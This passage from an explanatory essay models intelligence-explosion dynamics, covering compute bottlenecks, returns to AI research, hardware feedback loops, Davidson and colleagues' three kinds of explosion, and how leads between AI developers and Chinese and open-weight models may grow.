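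If companies stopped adding chips, this kind of progress would stop too. They could instead look for better algorithms for a given scale, but at small scale such progress has been slow. With a budget of 10^16 calculations, tiny by current standards, algorithms improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give for hardware. The small-scale rate of 1.5-fold a year from the earlier table gives an r of at most 0.47. Davidson lowers his estimate of the returns for a similar reason. The computing needed to classify images halved every nine months according to Epoch AI, but only every 16 months according to an OpenAI study that held performance fixed. Assuming the same research effort, using the slower figure lowers r by 44 per cent.

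These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), far fewer than any leading model of 2023. Researchers have put much less work into scaling up LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, and left out reinforcement learning and other advances since 2023. Their findings also concern the cost of training a model, whereas the number of AI systems a company can use as researchers depends on the cost of running a model.

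Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs. They describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of two numbers, algorithm quality and training compute itself. If training compute is 100, improving algorithm quality from 20 to 100 raises capability from 2,000 to 10,000. Improving it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

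But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales *because* computing was growing. Researchers have little reason to look for a method that needs far more computing than anyone has, and no way to test it. If the stock of chips were fixed, they would have strong reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

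The record on GPT-2 gives this reply some support. GPT-2 is a small model by today's standards, yet the training time needed to match it has fallen 700-fold. That is about 2.5-fold a year, well above the small-scale rate that Gundlach and colleagues found. People have competed to lower this number, so it may reflect what researchers can do when they aim at a fixed target. However, many of their methods came from work on larger models. Nobody knows how much slower the gains would have been if everyone's computing had stopped growing in 2019.

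### Ways around the bottleneck

A company short of computing could run smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the chips for one large experiment can support a thousand small ones. This approach worked for Muon, the training method from the GPT-2 contest. But a single reduction in size doesn't remove the limit on research. Whitfill and Wu include the thousandfold gain in their frontier version and find that it changes neither σ nor the conditions for an explosion. The company starts with more experiments, but their number stays fixed as AI researchers multiply. To escape the limit, AI would have to keep learning more from ever smaller tests.

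The work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests that an invention that matters enormously at full size may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test. The Transformer, however, already had a clear advantage in their smallest comparisons. A researcher using small tests would have noticed that it was better, but would have greatly underestimated by how much.

AI researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully. Only about 20 of the 700 changes that Karpathy's agent tried were useful, so a researcher with perfect judgement could have found them with 35 times fewer experiments. No real researcher could do that, but AI's judgement seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in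 2025. Beating a person's choice is much easier than knowing in advance which experiment will succeed. Once a company has stopped running useless experiments, choosing more carefully can't save any more.

More AI labour doesn't automatically bring better judgement. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues describe, an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. It made cheap gains at first, but they had roughly levelled off by the time it had spent a few thousand dollars, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The agent's costs included the chips for its experiments, so a shortage of computing probably doesn't explain why it stalled. It appears to have run out of good ideas. (The agent's results come from a single run.)

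The most powerful reply is that better algorithms also let experiments need less computing power. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, point out that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster on the same chips. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, because neither input has become scarcer relative to the other. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is once again that r is above 1.

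AI is already helping companies get more out of their chips. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT‑5.6 Sol rewrote low-level code, which helped cut the cost of serving users by 20 per cent. It also reports that the model designed and ran hundreds of experiments on a small helper model, which made generating text more than 15 per cent more efficient. These gains apply to running finished models, so they mostly increase the supply of AI labour. Similar work would ease the bottleneck only if it also reduced the computing power that experiments need.

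Even if experiments needed less computing power, the bottleneck might remain. Suppose a company has enough chips for three full-size training runs every three months, and its algorithms become twice as efficient. It could now do six runs that match the old models, or three that produce better ones. If researchers can keep testing ideas at the old level, they get six useful experiments, but if each new idea has to work in the best current model, they still get only three. Whitfill and Wu's frontier version assumes the second case, so efficiency gains don't relieve the bottleneck in it. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of AI research needs tests near the size of the latest models, and whether that share will fall as AI gets better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

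### Experiments that would measure it

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data and should run experiments instead. One proposal is to give groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they invent. If groups with very little computing did nearly as well as the others, the argument that computing is a bottleneck would be much weaker. Another is to train models of many sizes with the same new algorithms, to find out how often a method that works in small runs also works in large ones.

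They also want controlled tests of how much software progress comes from better training data. If most of it does, an intelligence explosion might be less likely, because finding better algorithms would be only a small part of the work. But AI could also improve the data by checking and filtering it, or by building new practice tasks for models.

These experiments would be expensive, and outsiders might be unable to run the most important ones, because testing whether an algorithm works at the scale of the latest models takes enough computing to train such a model. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the question, partly because the underlying model of research could still be wrong.

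Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing their teams receive, perhaps using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both doubled.

Such a survey could detect an extreme bottleneck, since managers would say that extra researchers alone were nearly useless, but it would have difficulty detecting a moderate one. In the example with equal weights, doubling the researchers raises output by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5, 41 per cent if it is 1 and 46 per cent if it is 2. Few managers could judge their own team's progress that precisely. Asking about a hundred times as many researchers would separate the cases much better, as the answers should then be about 2-fold, 10-fold and 30-fold. However, managers would have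 to guess about a situation none of them has seen.

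## How AI progress pays for and improves hardware

The compute bottleneck argument assumes a fixed stock of chips. This assumption is useful for testing what software could do alone, but AI developers keep buying more chips, and the chips keep getting better. If AI speeds up either process, hardware becomes part of the feedback loop.

### How fast computing is growing

The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so it doubles about every seven months. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the number of chips produced only about doubles each year. Newer chips are more powerful, which probably explains much of the difference. Even at the slower rate, if the world's chips could run 270 million AI workers one year, they could run about 540 million the next,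 with no improvement in software.

The largest training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, estimates that the computing used in leading runs has grown about 4.5 times each year since 2010, while better algorithms have made training about three times as efficient each year. Multiplying the two gives the growth in *effective compute*, which counts efficiency gains as extra chips. By these estimates, extra computing accounts for a little more than half of the growth, and a software explosion on fixed chips would not have that contribution.

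Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) found in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, had been doubling its revenue from them about every 12 months. If these sales were $360 billion a year, four more years of doubling would take them to nearly $5.8 trillion, or roughly a twentieth of today's world economy. Spending on AI chips can't keep doubling every year for much longer than that unless the economy starts growing much faster.

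Electricity could become a limit at around the same time. In March 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before running into power and other limits. At 4.5-fold growth a year, that would take until about 2031. Even with enough power, developers could run short of chips or data, or training runs could become too large for their chips to exchange information quickly enough. So the current pace can probably continue for about five more years, or longer if AI helps to raise the limits.

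### Three loops through hardware

AI can add to the supply of computing in three ways. Better models earn more money or attract more investment, which pays for more chips. AI can also do the research that makes each chip better. Eventually, AI and robots could build and run the chip factories.

| Loop | What goes in | What comes out | Delay | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | AI revenue and investors' money | More chips for AI developers | Months, if factories have chips to sell | Capital, power, factory output |
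| Improving chips | AI research on chip design and manufacturing | More computing per chip and per unit of energy | Many months | The physics of computing |
| Making chips | Robots, and AI to direct them | More factories, and so more chips | Years | Energy and raw materials |

The purchasing loop is already running. Cunningham and colleagues consider this self-evident for individual companies, whose better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. The same loop could later work through the whole economy, if AI raises output and some of the extra output goes into computing. The two versions differ because one company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but when every company tries to do so, they compete for what the factories can make that year. Until new factories open, some of the chips that one developer adds would otherwise have gone to its rivals.

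AI that improves chips would have a larger effect on the total supply. Davidson and colleagues start from past data suggesting that computing per dollar has doubled about five times for each doubling of all research inputs, an r of 5. The industry has needed ever more researchers, as Bloom and colleagues showed, but it has gained a lot from them. AI could supply only the thinking, which Davidson and colleagues put at 60 per cent of the inputs, so they lower r to 3. Better chips can be used to train smarter models as well as to run more of them, which might double r to 6. They then lower it to 4 because researchers have already found the easy improvements, and somewhat further because current chip technology is approaching its limits.

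These adjustments are rough, and the first is the most doubtful. Multiplying 5 by 60 per cent assumes that thinking can partly replace laboratories and test equipment. If it can't, the need for them would limit chip research, as experimental compute may limit AI research. Davidson and colleagues still think r is comfortably above 1, and put the chance that this loop could sustain acceleration on its own at about 65 per cent. They expect AI to automate chip research later than software research, because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at companies that don't develop AI, and because the experiments are physical.

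Chip production needs physical labour too. If robots can build everything a factory needs, including more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. This gives an r of at least 1 before anyone improves the robots, unless raw materials become much harder to extract. *The industrial explosion* describes an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers. It estimates that more productive workers could double physical output, better-run organisations could triple it and additional manual workers could double it again, for a total increase of about tenfold. Fully autonomous factories could then double in number about once a year with current physical technology, whereas the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

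Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar answer from data on American industry. He uses published tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate how fast the economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. In *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a Forethought interview about this work, the main findings are that output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation, and that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier. Both calculations assume robots that can do every physical job, which nobody has built yet.

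The stock of AI chips can double every seven months because the industry is still small enough to draw money, workers and electricity from the rest of the economy. Once it can no longer increase its share of those resources, chip production can grow only about as fast as the economy. An economy that doubled every year would be growing far faster than any in history, but still more slowly than the stock of chips is growing now. So robot factories might at first only keep chip growth near its current pace.

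### Earning money or improving algorithms

A developer can use its AI to improve the AI's own algorithms or to earn money for hardware. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Benjamin Hoffman asks how to divide effort between the two. He was responding to the argument that a self-improving AI would leave all its rivals behind. He points out that this argument works only if self-improvement is the *fastest* route to better AI, not just a fast one. An AI that trades with the rest of the world might improve faster.

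In his model, a developer's capability depends on its software, S, and its hardware, H:

capability = S^a × H^b

The exponents a and b are the elasticities of capability with respect to each input. More capability means more work done, and each unit of work either improves the software by a fixed amount or pays for a fixed amount of hardware. Hoffman shows that capability grows fastest when the share of effort spent on algorithms is:

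a ÷ (a + b)

The rule comes from comparing what the last hour of work adds in each use. If an hour spent on algorithms adds more capability than an hour spent earning money for chips, the developer should spend more time on algorithms. As software improves, each further fixed gain is a smaller percentage improvement, until an hour is equally valuable in either use. From then on, the developer should increase software and hardware by the same percentage. Doubling both multiplies capability by 2^(a+b), so a + b takes the place of the feedback exponent p, and growth is explosive if a + b is above 1.

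Suppose a is 0.8 and b is 0.4. The developer should spend two thirds of its effort on algorithms and one third on earning money for chips. Neither input can produce an explosion alone, but together they can, because the exponents add up to 1.2. Each doubling of software and hardware then takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next two take 10.4 and 9.1, and capability rises a hundredfold in just over four years. If the developer spent all its effort on algorithms and never bought another chip, its exponent would be only 0.8, so progress would slow down and the hundredfold gain would take about 11 years.

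Hoffman finds that the best split stays the same if chips get cheaper every year, or if the AI's work earns more as the economy grows. The developer still spends a third of its effort on hardware and gets more for it. This result depends on the formula's elasticity of substitution between software and hardware, which is 1. If the two were harder to substitute for each other, cheaper chips would lead the developer to spend a smaller share of its effort on hardware. The growth cases also depend on the formula. In his opening example, where capability is the logarithm of S × H, an even split is still best, but capability rises ever more slowly even though a and b add up to 2.

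Investors can also pay for the chips. In the example, outside money could cover the third of total resources that goes to hardware, so the AI could work on algorithms full time. Any money beyond that would buy more chips than the ideal balance requires, because Hoffman assumes the developer can't buy algorithms.

He concludes that a project that has to buy hardware continues to depend on the wider economy. It needs customers who can pay, investors who will lend and chip makers who keep improving their products. This dependence grows as b increases relative to a. A project that relies almost entirely on private algorithms could still improve in relative isolation, as in the classic story of a self-improving AI. Progress can still be fast for a project that depends on the wider economy, since buying chips makes growth explosive in the example. This dependence also doesn't guarantee that rivals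 keep up. The model has only one developer, which can buy any number of chips without raising their price.

### When sectors feed each other

Hoffman's model leaves out the industry that sells the developer its chips. Davidson's 2023 report on a "compute-centric framework" was an early formal attempt to put the links into one model. In it, effective compute determines how much work AI can do. AI contributes to research on chips and algorithms, and its growing usefulness attracts more investment, all of which raises effective compute further. Davidson and colleagues note that even with very aggressive assumptions, the model's transition to superintelligence takes months, not hours or days.

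*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general theory. It models the economy as a network of sectors, in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

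A network with just two sectors shows how this works. Suppose the links are as follows:

| | If software is 1% better | If chips are 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Software improves faster by | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Chips improve faster by | 0.4% | 0.7% |

"Faster" here refers to the amount of improvement each year, not the percentage. If only software doubles, its yearly improvement rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or 1.6. The next doubling needs twice as much improvement as the last, so it takes longer. If only chips improve, their doublings also take longer each time. But if both double, each one's yearly improvement rises by a factor of 2^1.1, or 2.1, and the next doubling takes less time. Doubling times can therefore keep getting shorter only if both sectors improve.

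The 1.1 in this example is the *dominant eigenvalue* of the table. It measures how strongly the whole network feeds back on itself once the sectors are growing in balance. Growth is explosive if the eigenvalue is above 1. With a single sector, the eigenvalue is the feedback exponent p.

Strong links in one direction aren't enough. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in chips speeds up software by 0.8 per cent, but the same improvement in software speeds up chips by only 0.1 per cent. The links are now stronger on average, yet the eigenvalue falls to 0.98. Chip progress eventually slows because software does so little for it, and then software slows too. So it matters how much AI can help to design and build chips, as well as how much chips help AI.

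Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI. It reaches a singularity within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5 per cent automated. This result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, a condition similar to Tadepalli's that the human share of research keeps shrinking.

The finding that a little automation elsewhere could matter so much is more informative than the six-year date. Ord showed that a singularity needs rounds of improvement that keep getting shorter, but a new chip factory takes years to build. Six years leaves time for only a few rounds of factory building unless AI makes construction much faster. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises another problem with standard growth models, which assume that doubling the number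 of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. In practice, a research project has only so many useful tasks that can be done at once. The Epoch AI researcher who raises this problem still thinks automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion.

The purchasing loop could also determine whether an individual company's AI progress sustains itself. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, including Halperin, it does if three effects add up to more than 1: the research loop, the effect of buying more training compute (and data), and the effect of buying more compute for research. By their figures, the research loop contributes about 0.59, so the two purchasing effects would have to add more than about 0.41.

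Suppose that r is 1, that chips make up two thirds of research inputs, and that the company's spending on chips grows in line with its revenue. Leaving data aside, the condition holds if a 1 per cent gain in effective compute raises revenue by at least 0.25 per cent. A doubling would therefore have to raise revenue by about 19 per cent. Effective compute has recently grown 13.5-fold a year, and at that rate better models would have to increase revenue about 1.9-fold a year. Revenue at leading AI companies has grown faster than that, though some of the growth came from customers discovering what existing models could already do.

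This suggests that a company could accelerate even if its research loop is too weak to cause acceleration on its own. But the result assumes that chips stay available at the same price, which can't hold for long if every developer is growing this way. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration, partly because they expect the larger loops to be slower.

### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

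Davidson and colleagues use these differences in speed to distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only better software. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs AI to improve chips, and a "full-stack" explosion needs both of these, plus AI and robots to make more chips.

| Explosion | Slowest step | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
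|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about three months) | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| AI-technology | Producing a stock of new chips (many months) | 75% | 10^18-fold |
| Full-stack | Building new factories (years) | 90% | 10^23-fold |

The chances rise because each explosion includes the loops before it, and their returns parameters add together. If software has an r of 0.8 and chip technology has an r of 2, the total is 2.8, so a software loop that would die out on its own can still contribute to acceleration. The estimates are not independent, because both hardware loops would be weaker if extra computing turned out to add little intelligence. Davidson and colleagues call the numbers very rough and leave out regulation and conflict, so the overall chances are lower.

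The last column gives the estimated physical limit on each explosion. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year by their count, so the software figure amounts to 12 years of progress at the recent rate, and the full-stack figure to 23. Of the millionfold gain from better chips, only about a hundredfold is possible with current technology. The rest would bring chips close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing requires. Chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and another billionfold if people captured all the sun's output.

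Larger limits also give progress more time to accelerate. Davidson and colleagues think effective compute could conceivably double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as now. Their evidence that chip production could grow this quickly is that the number of fruit flies, and therefore of fly brains, can double in about a day under ideal conditions. Breeding flies is very different from manufacturing chips, and they acknowledge that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software.

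They consider three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress, so acceleration begins only when AI can expand the whole industry. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast. In the bumpy scenario, a software explosion raises effective compute about a thousandfold, then progress slows until the chip industry catches up. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips so much that progress never noticeably pauses.

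Who benefits depends on the scenario. A software explosion favours the developer that already has the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely an American company. If progress also needs better chips, the developer depends on suppliers in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion also requires miners, builders and power companies, and might favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. The bumpy scenario is especially difficult for a leading developer, because it could pull far ahead in software within months, then spend years waiting for chips from companies that also sell to its rivals.

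## Measuring a lead in time, in ratio and in absolute terms

Suppose one AI developer is five weeks ahead of another, and still five weeks ahead a year later. Its advantage may have shrunk, stayed the same or become enormous, depending on how fast both developers are improving and how the advantage is measured.

A *time lead* is the time between the leader reaching a level and a follower reaching it. The *relative advantage* is the ratio between their levels, and the *absolute advantage* is the difference. If the leader's algorithms have an efficiency of 36 and the follower's have 35.4, the relative advantage is 1.017, a lead of just under 2 per cent, and the absolute advantage is 0.6.

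The reason for the lead matters too. A developer with a *head start* began earlier on the same growth path as its rival. A developer with a *speed advantage* progresses faster from the same level, for example because it has more chips.

### A head start of five weeks

The simplest case has two developers and no spillovers, so neither benefits from the other's improvements, although real followers can copy. Both follow the equation rate = k × A^p, starting from level 1 with k equal to 1 per year. The follower starts 0.1 years, or about five weeks, after the leader. The figures below are calculated from that equation and are not estimates for real companies.

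| p | Years since the leader started | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 1.085 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 1.017 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.49 | 1.105 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 10 | 22,026 | 19,930 | 1.105 | 2,096 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.67 | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 100 | 9.1 | 11 | 91 |

The follower is always where the leader was five weeks ago, so the leader's relative advantage is its growth over the last five weeks. If p is 0.5, percentage growth slows and the ratio of leader to follower shrinks towards 1. If p is 1, the leader grows 10.5 per cent every five weeks and the ratio stays constant. If p is 2, percentage growth keeps speeding up and the ratio grows without limit. The leader then reaches infinity after exactly one year, when the follower is only at 10, and the follower reaches infinity five weeks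 later.

The absolute advantage is the amount the leader has added in the last five weeks. It grows at any p above zero, because the leader adds more in each period than in the one before. At a p of 0.5, the absolute advantage grows almost fivefold while the ratio falls nearly to 1.

The ratio is probably the best measure of a lead when developers compete directly, since 36 AI researchers have little advantage over 35.4. If the reward goes to whoever reaches the goal first, as with a patent, a five-week lead could be decisive whatever the ratio. The absolute gap matters when the leader can use its surplus for something separate. In the example where p is 1, an advantage of only 10.5 per cent eventually amounts to about 2,100 times the workforce that either developer started with.

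### How fast the ratio would grow

A p of 2 is an extreme case because, in the Jones law, it requires that researchers never duplicate each other's work and that ideas never get harder to find. Yudkowsky's "fully naive" calculation about Moore's law makes the same assumptions.

The earlier example, in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months, can also be used with values of r closer to the published estimates. If the follower starts four months after the leader, the leader is already twice as efficient. The table shows how this advantage changes as the leader improves.

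| r | Ratio after the leader's first doubling | After a thousandfold gain | After a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 3.5 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 21 | 5,200 |

At an r of 1.2, the middle value in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the leader takes about 30 months to make its thousandfold gain, and its advantage grows from twofold to 3.5-fold in that time. At an r of 2, its advantage reaches 21-fold after 19 months and 5,200-fold just over two months later. At an r of 0.8, the leader loses nearly all of its relative advantage even though it is still four months ahead.

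Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between the leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, and thinks this would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Cunningham and colleagues warn that companies with fairly small differences in technical skill could end up with very different capabilities and power. The equation supports both claims if growth is accelerating, but the size of the effect differs enormously between an r of 1.2 and an r of 2. Neither paper estimates how wide the gap would become.

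The ratio between two developers' levels can grow without limit even if neither level becomes infinite in a finite time. In the earlier example of three-month rounds, the level goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and it remains finite after any number of rounds. A rival one round behind trails by a factor of 2 after the first round, then 3, 7 and 43.

A relative advantage can also be temporary. If two developers followed Ord's sketch of an intelligence explosion, the ratio between them would grow while progress accelerated, hold steady during the exponential phase and shrink as progress levelled off. If both levelled off at the same point, the follower would catch up completely, even though it had never progressed faster than the leader did at the same level.

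### More chips instead of an earlier start

Now suppose that both developers start on the same day at the same level, but one has twice as many chips. AI does all the research, and neither developer adds any chips, so the earlier equation for automated research applies to both:

rate of progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If r is below 1, β is greater than λ, and after a long time efficiency is approximately:

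A = constant × C^(λ/(β−λ)) × t^(1/(β−λ))

The constant and the time t are the same for both developers, so only their chips, C, can make a difference. Dividing the top and bottom of λ/(β−λ) by β turns it into r/(1−r). The ratio between the two developers' efficiencies therefore approaches:

(ratio of chips)^(r/(1−r))

With twice the chips, the limit is 2 if r is 0.5 and 16 if r is 0.8. If r is 1 or more, there is no limit. These results follow algebraically from the standard model rather than from evidence about real developers.

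The limit can take a long time to matter. The next table again uses a λ of 0.6 and assumes that the developer with fewer chips takes four months to double its efficiency for the first time.

| r | Efficiency ratio after 1 year | After 3 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 25 | none |
| 1.2 | 4.0 | about 4 million | none |

After one year, the leader is ahead by a factor of between 1.6 and 4 in every case. After three years, the outcomes have almost nothing in common. (At an r of 1.2, the leader is by then within four months of infinity, so nobody should take the 4 million literally.)

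These ratios understate the difference in research capacity, because the number of AI researchers is the number of chips multiplied by efficiency. At an r of 0.8, the leader would eventually have 16 times its rival's efficiency and 32 times as many AI researchers. The efficiency ratios approach the same limits if both developers keep adding chips at the same percentage rate.

Adding experimental compute to the simple model can produce a limit that the model otherwise lacks. If labour has a third of the weight in research and σ is 1, the exponent becomes r/(1 − r/3). When r is 1.2, the exponent is 2, so twice the chips give a limit of 2² = 4.

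A speed advantage makes the time lead keep growing, even if the relative advantage has a limit. With λ at 0.6, a developer with twice its rival's chips progresses 52 per cent faster from any given level, so it reaches every level in about two thirds of the time. It is four months ahead at the level its rival reaches after one year, and a year ahead at the level its rival reaches after three. At an r of 0.5, the developer with fewer chips keeps falling further behind in months, but always has more than half the leader's efficiency.

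More chips can eventually make up for a late start, unless progress accelerates too steeply. If the developer with fewer chips starts a year before its rival, the rival catches up about 35 months after that first start, whether r is 0.8, 1 or 1.2. But if r is 2, the early developer's progress reaches infinity after 21 months, before the rival can catch up. A head start can also turn into a speed advantage if the better model earns enough money to pay for more chips.

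### How long models stay in front

Measured leads between developers have mostly been short. Epoch AI calculated how long each model stayed at the top of its capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, 17 other models had taken the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of those 17, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

The seven-week figure is for individual models. A company can stay in front for many months by overtaking its own models, as OpenAI has often done. Going by the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI had the top model from September 2024 to June 2026, except for two periods of about three weeks when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro led.

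OpenAI's margin was sometimes tiny, however. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Anthropic had roughly matched OpenAI in about seven weeks, but OpenAI still counts as the leader because Epoch AI ranks models by their central scores. For the same reason, some changes of leader may not reflect any real difference in capability. Epoch AI estimates that counting only statistically significant changes would make several of the leads moderately longer.

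Commercial leads have followed a different pattern. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, from April 2026, describes the lead in AI passing from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic in about half a year. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue from businesses that spring, although OpenAI had the higher score on Epoch AI's index. A revenue lead could matter for later progress because revenue pays for chips, and Anthropic reached its end-of-2026 revenue target eight months early. But such a lead may not last either, since several business customers told Axios that they avoid long commitments so that they can switch to another company's models.

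All these comparisons use models that companies have released. For its own AI research, a company can use newer models that outsiders have never tested, such as the three unreleased models in METR's study of Anthropic. The lead that matters for self-improvement could therefore be longer or shorter than the public one.

### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared the best open-weight models with the best closed models for Epoch AI in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Since January 2026, the open models have been four months behind on average, with a gap of 8 points on the index. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months.

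The top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a gap of 8 points corresponds to nearly seven months, rather than four. One likely reason for the difference is that the top score rises in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 152 when it came out in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro became the first model to exceed that score. Three days after Kimi's release, GPT-5.5 Pro scored almost 8 points more. Kimi's lag is five months if we count from when a model first passed its score, and between six and seven if we divide the new gap by the average pace.

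The leading models have all been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a lag ranging from four to 14 months. Its more recent data suggest that little has changed. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored 153.2, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier. It was about 8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, a gap equal to nearly seven months of progress at the average pace.

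By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", with the two countries trading the lead several times since early 2025 (Business Today, 2026). In March 2026, Anthropic's best model was ahead by only 2.7 per cent. Batycka's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Shows US-China AI Gap Has Collapsed to 2.7%* gives this lead as 39 Elo points over ByteDance's best model.

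On the standard Elo scale, a model that is 39 points ahead should win about 56 per cent of direct comparisons. Expressing that lead as 2.7 per cent is much less informative, because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the lead to 1.6 per cent without changing the leader's chance of winning. The two measurements could both be right if six months of progress makes a clear difference on difficult tests but only a modest one in direct comparisons.

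These lags don't show whether the leaders have a head start or a speed advantage. A head start alone should keep the lag about the same, while a speed advantage should make it grow. The increase from three months to four for open models is too small to be strong evidence for either, and a follower that copies the leader can keep the lag short even if the leader is faster.

The lags also don't show who has the better algorithms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model from April 2026, has nearly the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out more than eight months earlier. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek needed about a seventh of the training compute. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but if it is roughly right, DeepSeek used its training compute more efficiently than OpenAI had. A company can be behind in capability because it has less computing power, even if its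 algorithms are just as good.

### What a few months would be worth

The relative advantage that a time lead gives depends on how fast efficiency is growing. If efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a developer four months (a third of a year) ahead has an advantage of 3^(1/3), or about 1.4-fold. If progress ran ten times as fast, those four months would contain 40 months of progress at the current pace, and the advantage would be 3^(10/3), or about 39-fold.

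| Time lead | Efficiency ratio at the current pace | At twice the pace | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Four months | 1.4 | 2.1 | 39 |
| Seven months | 1.9 | 3.6 | about 600 |

Doubling the pace, which is roughly what METR thinks has already happened at Anthropic, makes only a modest difference to a lead of a few months. Increasing it tenfold makes a huge difference, because the time lead is part of the exponent.

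We can also express the four-month lead in points on Epoch AI's index, using Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that a model gains 6.5 points when efficiency rises about 2.7-fold. A 1.4-fold advantage equals 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error for most models. A 39-fold advantage equals 24 points, as much as the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The result depends heavily on the current rate of progress. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that efficiency already grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a four-month lead gives a 2.2-fold efficiency advantage now and would give a more than 2,000-fold advantage if progress were ten times faster.

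The calculation assumes that the follower stays four months behind after progress speeds up. This would happen if each developer sped up when its own models became good enough to do the research. The leader would reach that point first and make 40 months' worth of progress in the four months before the follower got there. Both would then improve at the faster pace, and the ratio would stay at 39. A single tenfold speed-up, like the one Ord describes, is enough to open this gap, even if progress doesn't accelerate further.

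If both developers instead got equally good AI researchers on the same day, perhaps because the follower could rent the leader's model, the ratio would stay at 1.4 and the follower would be only 12 days behind.

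## How improvements reach rival developers

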